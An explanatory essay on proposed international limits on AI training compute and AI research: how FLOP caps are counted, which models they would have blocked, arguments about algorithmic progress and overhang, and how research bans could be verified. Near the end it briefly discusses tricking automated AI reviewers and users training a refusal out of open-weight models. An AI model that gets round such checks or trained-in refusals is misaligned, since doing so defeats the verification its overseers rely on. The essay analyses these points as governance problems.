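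MIRI grants that this favours a higher limit, but gives it little weight. Another reader of its post thought ease of enforcement should come first. If 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about a day, turned out to be enough for superintelligence, no agreement could enforce a limit that low, so the reader wanted a plan that didn't depend on one. But a limit chosen for ease of enforcement may be high enough to allow the training of a dangerous model, even if everyone complies with it.

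### What counts towards the total

A developer could stay under almost any cap by splitting the work into stages and counting only the last one, which the proposals try to prevent. Scher and colleagues define a training run to include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for the best training settings, as long as these change the model's parameters. They also count low-precision operations in full. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but each 8-bit operation counts the same toward the cap.

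Aguirre goes further by counting all the computation behind a model's output. A fine-tuned model's total includes the compute used to train the model it started from. A distilled model, which learns from the outputs of a stronger one, has the stronger model's compute included in its total too. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model and then 10²⁴ FLOP to train a small one on the large model's outputs. The small model would ordinarily be counted at 10²⁴ FLOP, but Aguirre counts it at 5.01 × 10²⁶, which is under his cap and well above the threshold for reporting it.

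Counting the compute used to generate training data would close an important loophole, but someone would have to track where all the data came from. A lot of text on the web now comes from AI models, often without a label. Aguirre stops the count wherever a person has made a significant change to the input, and inspectors would have to decide what "significant" means.

He also leaves out trial models that people train and then discard, so his count, like the European Commission's, mostly excludes the compute used to search for better methods.

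### Which coding assistants the caps would have prevented

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, all open-weight models that can also write code.

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, applied from the start, would have prevented all five models. A cap of 10²⁵ would have prevented GPT-4 and Grok 4 but allowed the three open-weight models, and a cap of 10²⁷ would have allowed all five. This assumes that each model was built without help from the others. If a developer trained a smaller model partly on the outputs of a larger one, a cap that stopped the larger model would have made the smaller one worse.

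Today's most important assistants are harder to compare with the limit, because companies rarely publish how much compute they used to train them. If the largest runs had kept growing fourfold a year from Grok 4, they would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP around the beginning of 2026. But GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so the largest runs may not have kept growing. Every coding assistant now on sale might be legal under Aguirre's cap, and the next generation might be too. Somebody who wants to stop before more capable assistants exist therefore can't rely on a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP.

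A cap adopted now would not remove any of these models, but it could restrict what developers do with them. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, so that it would reason through a problem before answering. The difference between the compute estimates for the two models suggests that this further training took up to about 10²⁴ FLOP. Both estimates are rounded, so the difference is very uncertain, but even a fifth of it would exceed the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP. Coding assistants owe much of their skill to this kind of training, so the post-training limit might be the most important number for them in MIRI's agreement.

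### Why FLOP is only a proxy for coding ability

Aguirre describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. One model may learn to drive a car and another to write software with the same amount of training compute. Scher and colleagues deal with this by letting officials exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other safe uses from the cap.

The connection is closer among language models, but still loose. Companies use scaling laws and small experiments to predict a large model's loss from its training compute. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. MIRI points out that nobody can tell from the loss alone what a model can do. To predict coding ability, a researcher has to connect the loss to a score on a coding test, and then show that the test resembles real programming. The laws also assume that algorithms and data quality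 stay the same, but both change.

Training compute also excludes the compute used to run the model after training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that laws on frontier AI largely assume that more capable systems will come from larger pretraining runs, while companies are turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Coding is well suited to such methods because an assistant can write ten versions of a function, run the tests on each and keep one that passes. This lets it solve problems that it would fail at the first attempt, without adding to the training total.

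Aguirre's count includes the computation used to generate each answer, but this adds almost nothing to the total. A model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to generate a million tokens, roughly one seven-billionth of his cap of 10²⁷ FLOP.

Al Ramiah and colleagues still defend compute as the main trigger because it is objective and measurable, and because governments can act on it before an uncontrollable model exists. Before a run, a developer has to know roughly how many chips it will need and for how long, but can only guess what the model will be able to do.

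### Limits on chip speed

A limit in FLOP/s restricts how fast a cluster can compute, which a limit on total FLOP doesn't. Even a slow cluster can reach any total if it runs long enough. Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s equals about 10,000 H100s at peak speed. A cluster of that size would need more than three years at full speed to reach their other limit, 10²⁷ FLOP, so the speed limit would usually stop a developer first.

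Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s applies to running a model, not to training one. He wants to prevent AI systems from operating too quickly for people to control. But that is the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s, a very high limit for a coding assistant. In theory, that much compute could generate 700 million tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model. Even at a tenth of that rate, it could run 700,000 copies at once, each writing 100 tokens per second. A company could automate a huge amount of AI research within the limit.

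Limits on computing speed also raise the question of what counts as one cluster. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, required companies to report data centres capable of 10²⁰ FLOP/s if their internal connections were fast enough. According to *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, the order's separate threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for models applied only to training in such a data centre. A developer who spread a run over several smaller sites might not have had to report it.

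Scher and colleagues try to avoid this with a broader definition. They treat chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them, or work together on a task. The last condition covers distant sites with ordinary connections, but inspectors can only apply it if they know what the chips are doing.

### Rules triggered by measured ability

Regulating the ability itself would be more direct. A law could apply to any model that passes a certain test of programming or AI research, however much compute its developer used. MIRI would ideally do this, but it sees the same obstacle as with Amodei's capability thresholds, which is that a model can only be tested after it is trained.

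Aguirre combines both kinds of rule. Below his compute caps, he sorts AI systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out long tasks without much human oversight, in generality if it can handle tasks it was not specifically trained for, and in intelligence if it matches human experts. A coding assistant that worked alone for hours, dealt with many other subjects and programmed as well as an expert would be strong in all three. Its developer would need a national authority to approve a safety and security plan before training. But that requires the developer to predict the result of the training, which MIRI thinks nobody can do with confidence.

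One way round the problem is to let developers train the model but restrict what they do with it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests capping the ability of the models that companies may use to automate AI research. Under its preferred version, which uses a date instead of a test, a company could use a model for this purpose only if it had finished training it perhaps nine months earlier. That wait is several times longer than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants. A date is much easier to check than an ability, but a longer wait does nothing to prevent theft. Ideally, the AI Futures Project would limit the level of risk instead, as judged by independent assessors, but it says this needs more preparation.

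Tests can also help governments choose the compute limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't trust them as the main trigger, because a test for known dangers can miss unknown ones. They would instead give models a broad set of tests and adjust the limit when a new model matched an earlier model's score with less compute.

Under MIRI's agreement, inspectors could also test models during approved runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. They could ask for copies of the unfinished model and stop the run if they saw worrying abilities. This catches some problems before training ends, but it only works for runs that developers declare. A low score may also just mean that the testers didn't know how to get the best out of the model. That is a serious possibility with a coding assistant, since the same model can do much better with the right tools and more time.

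## The case that smaller actors would carry on regardless

A compute limit applies only to training runs above a set size. A university group that tests a new training method on eight chips for a week stays far below the threshold of every proposed ban, and so does a company that builds better tools around a model it already has. Opponents of a halt conclude that AI would keep getting more capable during one.

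One claim is that under a limit on training runs, people would keep improving AI by permitted means until a permitted run could produce the system the limit was meant to prevent. The other is that if governments blocked the largest runs, researchers would look harder for better methods, and the dangerous system would arrive sooner than without a halt, or end up in many more hands.

The leak claim is much easier to defend, but it shows only that a halt is temporary. Scholl accepts this and still supports a halt. Anyone arguing that a halt is worse than doing nothing has to defend the backfire claim.

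### How AI improves without a forbidden run

A language model only produces text. To turn it into a coding assistant, a developer writes a program, often called a harness, that sends the model a task, carries out the commands in its reply, sends back the results, and repeats this until the task is done. The harness also controls which files the model receives and what happens after a failed test. A basic harness takes a few hundred lines of code. A developer can improve it by testing the old and new versions with the same model on the same tasks and keeping whichever does better. The model's parameters never change, so this work involves no training run that a halt would cover.

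A company can also improve a coding assistant by giving it a text file that explains how the company's software works and which mistakes to avoid. A program can then try thousands of wordings and keep those that help the assistant solve the most tasks. Inspectors can find a data centre by its cooling equipment, but they have no comparable way to find a text file.

Another way to get more out of a fixed model is to let it try more often. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a reliable test can recognise a correct answer, then the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

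1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds half the time would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts and a 97% chance in five. One that succeeds 1% of the time would have a 63% chance in a hundred attempts. The gains are smaller in practice because models tend to repeat their mistakes, and a model that never finds the answer gains nothing. Making repeated attempts also requires a test that takes little compute. Programmers often have one, but an AI researcher usually has to train a model to find out whether a new training method works, and training takes compute.

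Post-training can improve a model further. If it is worth 5 to 20 times more training compute, as estimates cited by Heim and Koessler suggest, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with up to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about what OpenAI used for GPT-4. MIRI's separate limit on post-training would prevent some of this gain, but a cap on only the original training run would not.

Improvements to tools and instructions also have limits. The first good harness probably helps more than the tenth, and testing new versions takes a lot of inference, which would become expensive if governments also restricted data centres. Some promising ideas, such as large teams of AI agents that divide up a project, may not work well until the underlying models are better. Work on tools and instructions could make today's assistants a few times more useful without ever producing one that does AI research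 on its own. Smaller actors' progress during a halt would therefore depend mostly on better training methods.

Researchers can look for algorithmic improvements on permitted hardware. They train one small model in the usual way and another with the proposed change, using the same amount of compute, and compare how well the two predict new text. If the change helps, they repeat the comparison at several larger sizes to see whether the advantage lasts. A trial might use 10²⁰ FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's agreement would leave unmonitored, could run about 2,000 such trials in a year at 40% of peak speed. Some changes that help small models do nothing for large ones, so many of the results might not carry over, but a compute cap does not stop anyone from running the trials.

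### From data centres to home computers

Suppose a dangerous system would take 10²⁵ FLOP to train with today's methods. Training it in 90 days would take 3,250 H100s running at 40% of peak speed. For a single H100 to do the job in the same time, the run would have to become 3,250 times cheaper. At the rate Belrose cited, cheaper chips would contribute a factor of 16 over ten years. Better algorithms would have to provide the remaining factor of about 200, or between seven and eight halvings of the compute required.

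Cheaper chips make the run easier to afford and to hide, but it would still be illegal because it takes 10²⁵ FLOP. Better algorithms can also bring it below the cap by reducing the compute it needs. After a tenfold improvement, the run in this example would no longer exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold for MIRI's ban, although it would still need approval.

Some opponents of a halt expect the necessary hardware to shrink over about ten years, first to a small private data centre, then to the kind of home server that people use to mine bitcoin, and finally to an ordinary personal computer. As it did, governments would need to take over or close private data centres, restrict the sale of parts that people could assemble into a cluster, and eventually confiscate the fastest home machines. Thousands of home computers can also train a model together over the internet, though slowly, so governments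 might want to block encrypted traffic that could hide this. Each country would also have to let rivals inspect its secret military sites. The opponents doubt that any government would go that far, however frightened its leaders were, and expect that someone would break the rules.

The argument that smaller actors would carry on is a good one against a permanent halt that relies on compute limits alone, but it is weaker against a short halt. In the first year, governments would not need to confiscate anybody's computer, because the runs they wanted to stop would still need thousands of chips. Supporters of a one-year pause complain that critics use the bitcoin miner as an excuse for doing nothing. Their complaint is fair if the year is useful for something and governments have decided what to do when it ends.

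The worst stages of the process may also never come. Nobody has shown that a dangerous system could run on a home computer, let alone be trained on one. How quickly the necessary compute would fall depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which a halt could change.

### Whether a halt would speed up the search for better methods

Steven Byrnes, a full-time researcher on the risks of advanced AI, wrote *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023) a month after the open letter that called for a six-month pause. He guessed that work on larger models competes with work on better algorithms, so interfering with larger models would speed up progress on algorithms.

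A reader objected that more powerful language models help people write code and do research faster, so stopping them should also slow algorithmic progress. Byrnes replied with considerations on both sides.

A halt could slow the search for better algorithms in these ways:

- Coding and research assistants would be worse than they would otherwise have been.
- Some improvements may only come from doing very large runs and seeing what happens.
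- AI companies would earn less, and so have less to spend on research.

It could also speed the search up:

- Large runs may distract researchers from working on algorithms.
- Reaching the cutting edge would cost less, so a wider range of companies and researchers could get there. With nobody allowed to win by training a bigger model, they would compete more narrowly on algorithms.

Byrnes thought a halt would probably lead to more algorithmic progress overall, but said he wasn't very confident. Much of his disagreement with the reader was about assistants, which he put in the same category as programming aids such as PyTorch, a software library many AI researchers use. This comparison was easier to believe in 2023 than it is now that Claude writes most of the code for Anthropic's products. If assistants speed up research a lot, preventing better ones would slow the search for algorithms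 more than Byrnes expected. But researchers who lost their large runs would still have today's assistants.

Other opponents go further and argue that a halt would push many highly skilled, well-funded researchers into a broad search for other methods. They think nearly all AI research now stays close to methods that already work and neglects promising ideas from neuroscience and older computer science. The best-funded researchers have little reason to explore these ideas while a larger model reliably gives them a better product, and a halt would take that option away. Some might take their knowledge to smaller companies, which would look more attractive once the big ones could no longer use their main advantage.

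A halt would also change who makes the discoveries. A large company with a guarded laboratory may keep a better method secret for a while, but twenty small companies with ordinary security are more likely to lose it to a thief or a departing employee. Even if a halt did not bring the dangerous system any sooner, it could enable more people to build it.

In *Cruxes for overhang*, an analysis from the time of GPT-4, the research group AI Impacts doubts that effort shifts so easily. It considers three ways a company that stopped enlarging its training runs could make faster progress on algorithms. First, staff who had worked on scale might switch to algorithms. AI Impacts finds this somewhat plausible, but suspects that AI researchers are not so interchangeable. Second, the company might move money to algorithm research, but a shortage of money doesn't seem to be what holds that research back.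 Third, the company might have been making less algorithmic progress than it easily could have, but AI Impacts asks why it wasn't already doing more.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that competition will stop frontier companies from pursuing fundamentally new methods as long as larger language models keep getting better. A company that spent two years on a strange idea could fall behind rivals who just trained bigger models, even if the idea was worth trying for the field as a whole. If scaling stopped working, according to the post, there would be a few months of confusion while companies looked through the proposals they already had and tried them out.

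The post is about a natural limit to scaling, but a legal limit would give companies a similar reason to return to research ideas they had set aside. One large difference is that a company that finds a promising method after a natural limit can immediately give it as much compute as it likes, while under a legal cap it could use only the compute the law allows.

OpenAI's spending also suggests that a halt would free little compute for research. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of the company's research and development compute in 2024. If OpenAI had cancelled every final run and given the chips to its researchers, the compute for other work would have grown from 90.4% of the total to 100%, an increase of about 11%, which would not transform the field. A halt could have a larger effect on the direction of research, though, because some experiments exist only to prepare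 the next large run, and researchers could replace them with tests of new ideas. The estimate also doesn't cover what the best people spend their time thinking about.

Large companies already pay many people to look for better algorithms, since an algorithm that halves the cost of training is worth more to them than to anyone else. Making compute scarce would give them another reason to look, but it could also reduce total funding for AI research. Investors have put enormous sums into AI because they expect larger models to be more profitable. As an invented example, suppose this boom has increased AI funding from 1 unit to 10 while cutting the share that goes to unusual methods from 30% to 5%. Unusual methods then get 0.5 units instead of 0.3. If a halt ended the boom, they could get a larger share of the funding but less money.

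A halt might also discourage people whose interest in AI isn't specific to language models. If governments banned large runs because advanced AI could kill everyone, a young researcher might decide against working on any route to it. But the ban could equally convince a few determined people that advanced AI was within reach. There has never been a halt of this kind, so the arguments on either side rest mostly on informed guesses about how researchers and investors would behave.

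### If the dangerous system comes from a new method

The objection is strongest for people who, like Byrnes, don't expect language models to become dangerous enough to matter. In June 2026 he added a note saying that he basically stood by his post but regretted using the word "plateau". Chess programs improve with every version but will never take over the world. Similarly, he thinks language models may keep getting better at many things while always remaining bad at others that an AI system would need to change the world radically.

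Byrnes thinks the value of a pause on larger models depends on what kind of system will be dangerous. A pause is probably good if that system will be a language model, and may be good if it will be only loosely related to today's systems. If it will be even less related, a pause is probably counterproductive, because the main obstacle is then a missing idea. Larger language models do little to supply that idea, but they occupy people and money that a halt would redirect to finding it.

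He also expects the new method to need little compute. In his estimate, a human brain performs fewer operations per second than a single good AI chip and almost certainly has less memory than a thousand of them. He concludes that, with the right algorithms, the compute used for GPT-4, or much less, should be plenty for a system that changes the world.

A rough calculation shows what this would mean for the caps. One H100 running at peak speed for twenty years, about as long as a person takes to grow up, performs

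(9.89 × 10¹⁴) × (6.3 × 10⁸) ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

If a machine could learn as efficiently as a child, a halt on large runs would not stop anyone from training it. The training would use less compute than the limit in every proposed ban, including MIRI's. It would exceed the threshold above which MIRI's proposal requires approval, but someone could do it secretly on sixteen unmonitored H100s in about three years.

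The calculation rests on assumptions that favor the objection. Nobody knows how much computation a brain performs, and evolution gives a child a head start that researchers would have to reproduce. They would also have to run many failed attempts before one succeeded. Most new methods would still run on the same kind of chips and would probably improve with more of them, so limits on compute could slow the search even if the final system was small.

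Byrnes also dislikes the redirection because he thinks AI would be slightly less dangerous if language models were enough. He expects the alternatives to rely much more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks generally makes a system harder to keep safe. A halt that moved the field from language models to such systems could then do harm even if it didn't bring the date forward. One reader of the post wondered whether unknown algorithms might be easier to control, which is possible but optimistic.

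Byrnes gives few of his technical reasons in public because he worries that they could help somebody build the system. This is consistent with his view, but it leaves outsiders little to check. Some of what he does say also counts against a rapid backfire. When a reader pointed out that a huge number of people already work on algorithms, Byrnes answered that insights don't appear as soon as people look for them. Judea Pearl published belief propagation, a method for reasoning with probabilities, in 1982, and Byrnes could see no good reason why nobody had published it twenty years earlier. If good ideas can go undiscovered for decades, sending more people to look for one may not produce it within a few years either.

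Astral Codex Ten gives a crude estimate of how long it might take for an advance as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to arrive. It uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a situation that has lasted t years will probably last about another t. Under a common version of the rule, the chance that it lasts at least s more years is t ÷ (t + s). The transformer appeared nine years before the post, so the chance of going another nine years without an equally important advance is 9 ÷ 18, or 50%. The chance of going three more years without one is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of such an advance within three years. The method uses only the date of the last breakthrough, so the number deserves little weight. Still, it shows that someone can doubt language models without expecting the alternative to be far away.

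How much this should worry a supporter of a halt depends on the probabilities. Suppose a halt would delay the dangerous system by five years if it comes from larger language models, and bring it forward by one year if it comes from a new method. If p is the probability that it comes from language models, the average delay is 5p − (1 − p) years, which is positive whenever p is more than one in six. With these numbers, someone who thought language models were probably a dead end could still favour the halt. If the two effects were equally large, p would have to be more than one half. Neither Byrnes nor his critics give figures for the two effects, so it is hard to say how sceptical of language models someone would have to be to oppose a halt.

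### What happens when the halt ends

A halt can also backfire when it ends, because of the compute overhang that worried Belrose. AI Impacts defines an overhang as the extent to which leading companies could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. The size of the overhang is the factor by which they could increase their training compute.

Suppose that a three-year halt begins when the largest training run has used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the largest run would otherwise have grown fourfold a year. By the end of the halt it would have been 64 times larger, at 3.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If companies can catch up completely, one of them trains a model of that size as soon as the halt ends. If growth resumes at its old rate, the largest run a year after the halt uses 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the halt has delayed growth by three years. AI Impacts expects the outcome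 to fall between these two cases but doesn't know where.

Cheaper chips would provide only a small part of the jump. At the rate that Belrose cited, a dollar would buy about 2.3 times as much computing power after three years. Most of the remaining factor of 28 would have to come from spending more on chips. Companies might have bought those chips anyway, to run their existing models for customers. But if the halt also stopped data centre construction, most of those chips would not be there.

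AI Impacts has other reasons to doubt a full catch-up. Companies learn from each run how to do the next one, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better for a company that had completed one of 10²⁷ the year before. Better models also lead to further progress by bringing in revenue, investment, talented staff and user data, and they may speed up research directly. A company that went three years without better models would miss these benefits. Algorithmic progress is a stronger reason to expect catch-up. If researchers kept improving their methods during the halt, the first large run afterwards would use all the improvements at once, and the model could be much more capable than one would expect from its training compute.

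An overhang does harm only if the limit ends suddenly or companies find a way round it. The limit could end, for example, because nobody extends its expiry date, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it after a rival country announces a breakthrough. The jump in capabilities would then leave safety researchers with the least time to study AI systems just as those systems approached dangerous levels. AI Impacts suggests planning from the start for how the limit will end, for instance by raising it gradually or replacing it with safety tests.

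A rising ceiling on compute would spread out the increase, but it would not restrict the methods people had found in the meantime. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing AI, describes an ideal worldwide pause that would cover larger models, production of the chips most useful for training them, and algorithmic innovations that could significantly improve AI. It expresses more uncertainty about whether a partial pause would be good.

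## The case for restricting research as well as training runs

MIRI agrees with opponents of a halt that smaller actors would still make progress under a limit on training runs, and concludes that governments should restrict research too. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they see no other way to prevent that progress.

They worry about sudden jumps as well as steady algorithmic progress and the kind of new method that Byrnes expects. By one estimate they cite, the transformer alone reduced the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that might come with little warning.

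A short pause might not need research restrictions, but Barnett thinks governments would probably need some to restrain AI for more than a few months.

### What the draft agreement would ban

Article VIII of MIRI's draft agreement restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI significantly more capable, or greatly reduce the compute it needs
- methods for training a model across scattered sites, or for getting round the compute thresholds
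- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- faster or more efficient designs for AI chips

The rules on chips and on training spread across many sites mainly protect inspectors' ability to find violations. For example, more efficient chips use less electricity, so a data centre full of them is easier to hide.

An international technical body would sort restricted research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Controlled research could continue under monitoring. Member states would have to stop prohibited research on their territory and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. The wording is deliberately broad so that it covers cases such as a company in one country that employs somebody in a second to operate chips in a third.

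Every member state would have a representative in the division that draws these boundaries, but an Executive Council would have the final say. The council would start with only the United States and China as members, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. If waiting would be dangerous, the body's director could change the boundaries at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

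Research on particular applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, would stay lawful provided it didn't advance general abilities. People could also keep using existing models. It is less clear whether they could keep improving the software around those models. The draft's definition of frontier methods excludes prompting and other techniques that don't change a model's parameters, but its notes on Article VIII say the ban must cover better algorithms for inference. A company that improved a coding assistant's harness might or might not be breaking the rules, depending on which passage officials followed.

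The research rules and the compute cap support each other. Under a cap alone, a group that found a training method ten times more efficient could use it in any permitted run. Under the full agreement, runs above 10²² FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, so the group could use its discovery only on small, unmonitored clusters. Even there, the method would help. On MIRI's optimistic assumptions about chip speed, sixteen H100s can perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. With the new method, they could match a run that now takes 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the cap.

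Tests of models from permitted runs would also help officials see whether the ban was working. If models trained with the same compute kept getting better, the technical body could propose lower thresholds.

### Finding people who break the rules

Research is much harder to see than a large data centre. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examines how governments could check compliance, without settling which research they should ban. He has three kinds of violator in mind:

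- a secret government project with good security and perhaps hidden data centres
- an established developer, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, that officials know about and that generally obeys the law
- a rogue academic or small group with few resources, likely to make slow progress unless it finds a whole new approach

Scher lists 28 measures and groups them by what they target.

| Target | Number of measures | Examples |
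|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers; interviews with researchers |
| Known high-risk organisations | 12 | Automated review of research code; resident auditors |
| Declared AI chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods; screening what people use models for |
| Spread of models and knowledge | 3 | Preventing models that can do AI research; protecting unpublished algorithms |

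Some of these measures have encouraging precedents. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Other precedents are weaker. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none has ever done so. Scher also includes lie detectors, although scientists have not established that polygraphs work reliably for screening.

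He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways of finding secret projects. For known developers he prefers automated checks, such as an AI system that reads research code and reports only possible violations. But the earlier *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gave automated auditors its lowest grade for technical readiness, the grade for ideas without even a working prototype. Scher thinks some of the AI tools that programmers now use to look for bugs could be adapted. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the review happened every time and that nobody had tricked the AI reviewer.

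Human inspectors have an easier job if only a few people can do the research. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors listed by six developers for one model each. Allowing for companies that publish no such list, they estimated that the leading companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. In his later paper, Scher calls tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of people who matter.

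If inspectors interviewed 30,000 people twice a year, they would hold about 240 interviews every working day. The United States and China could afford that. The harder problem is knowing whom to interview. A new approach to AI could come from a neuroscientist or a hobbyist who is not on the inspectors' list, and Scher and colleagues concede that such work might take only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

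Scher expects most people to stop once the research is illegal, because they could face prison and social stigma and investors would withdraw their money. He guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10% of its previous level, but he calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the law. Progress might fall by less than effort, since those who continued could be unusually able or funded by a government. But they would have to work in secret, with fewer colleagues and chips.

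Monitoring chips may not reveal secret research either. Many experiments need only a small cluster, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s in the world, though he did not study the question in detail. Such a cluster cost about $250,000 in 2025, and MIRI's proposed agreement would not monitor it. Larger experiments are easier to detect, and researchers can confirm some ideas only at larger scale. Scher still considers secret data centres the most difficult problem for the plan.

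### When copies of a model can do the research

At present, a government that wants a secret AI programme has to recruit people who know how to build frontier models. There are few of them, and their colleagues or a foreign intelligence service may notice if they disappear from their jobs. Capable coding assistants could remove the need to recruit them. Scher points out that most AI research now takes both human experts and compute, but will take only compute once models are good enough at it.

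A project with such a model and some hidden chips could run many copies of it as researchers without hiring anyone. Interviews, whistleblower rewards and the threat of prison would do little to stop it, because they work on people, and fewer people would know enough to report the project.

For this reason Scher wants to keep models that can automate the banned research from existing. An agreement might, for example, limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. These rules would probably prevent ordinary new coding assistants as well as dangerous ones, since developers will want to train a good coding assistant on a lot of code. A low score also would not prove that a model cannot automate the research, because nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

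If somebody trains a capable model anyway, the next step is to stop it from spreading. Companies could protect its parameters better, and governments could restrict the release of open-weight models. Scher doubts that a company's security would keep out a well-resourced state.

Governments could also try to control inference, though Barnett describes difficulties with this. AI companies already screen for some dangerous uses of their models and could fairly easily add AI research to the list, but it would be hard to prove to a foreign inspector that the screening covers everything. Barnett and colleagues suggest that developers instruct their models to refuse to help with algorithmic research. This is technically simple, but there is no reliable way yet to stop users from training the refusal out of an open-weight model.

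Automation helps inspectors in one respect because, as Scher notes, intensively monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people the same way.

Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that existing models could bring superintelligence much closer by doing research. By June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. If he is right, lists of researchers and regular interviews would already be losing their value by then. The plan would depend mostly on controlling chips, including those in small clusters that nobody knows how to find.

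### Objections at home

MIRI's researchers raise many of the objections to research restrictions themselves, so most of the replies come from people who favour the plan.

Any definition of the banned research would be hard to apply. For example, a way to train a medical imaging model on half the usual data might also work for a language model, and its inventor may not know that. Scher admits that predicting where research will lead is inherently difficult, and that improvements to training data are hard even to define. MIRI would address this by letting officials advise researchers and move the boundaries as the field changes. That would fix some mistakes, but researchers could never be sure that a project that was legal when they started it would still be legal when they finished.

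A ban on publishing and teaching also restricts free speech. Scher and colleagues point to American law on nuclear weapons, under which certain information is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone who has never worked for the government. It is unclear whether this law is constitutional. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The United States also treated cryptography as a military technology until 1996, which limited private development.

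These cases show that democracies have restricted research before, but AI research is harder to restrict than bomb design was. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that private companies and universities around the world already have much of the relevant knowledge. A gentler precedent is the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out some dangerous experiments with DNA. AI researchers could adopt similar guidelines, but these wouldn't stop a secret government project.

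Enforcing the ban would require a lot of surveillance. Researchers in sensitive fields might have monitoring software on their work computers and be interviewed by foreign officials. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He proposes automated tools that reveal as little as possible, and the draft agreement lets a researcher's own country oversee the interviews. Scher and colleagues also argue that if algorithms kept improving, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which would be worse. This is a good argument if the ban works, but if research continued in secret, governments might end up monitoring both researchers and home computers.

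The agreement would also give governments more power over AI, especially the American and Chinese governments. Scher and colleagues accept that this risks authoritarian abuse. They think the present course is more dangerous, because it could give one to ten people control of a superintelligence. But that danger arises only if somebody builds a superintelligence that its owners can control, and MIRI's main fear is that nobody will be able to control it. People who don't expect superintelligence soon have even less reason to accept the risk of government abuse.

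Barnett and colleagues say the world could still have many of the benefits of specialised AI. This is plausible for a system that reads X-rays, but it offers less to programmers, because the best coding assistants are general-purpose models, which would stay roughly as good as they are now. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would mean lost capabilities and costs to industry and financial markets.

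### States that stay outside or cheat

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. They expect most states to join an agreement that the United States and China both supported. For those that refused, they propose export controls on chips and economic sanctions, with sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. The risk of such a conflict is a drawback of the plan.

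Researchers might also move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Governments could pay them to do other work, as they did after the Soviet Union collapsed. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, gave former Soviet nuclear researchers peaceful work so that they wouldn't sell their skills abroad.

Barnett warns that even among members, a state with no secret programme may be unable to prove that it has none if it won't let inspectors into its classified research sites. He takes some hope from the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But research is harder to inspect than missiles are, so the treaties are a better precedent for monitoring data centres than for monitoring research.

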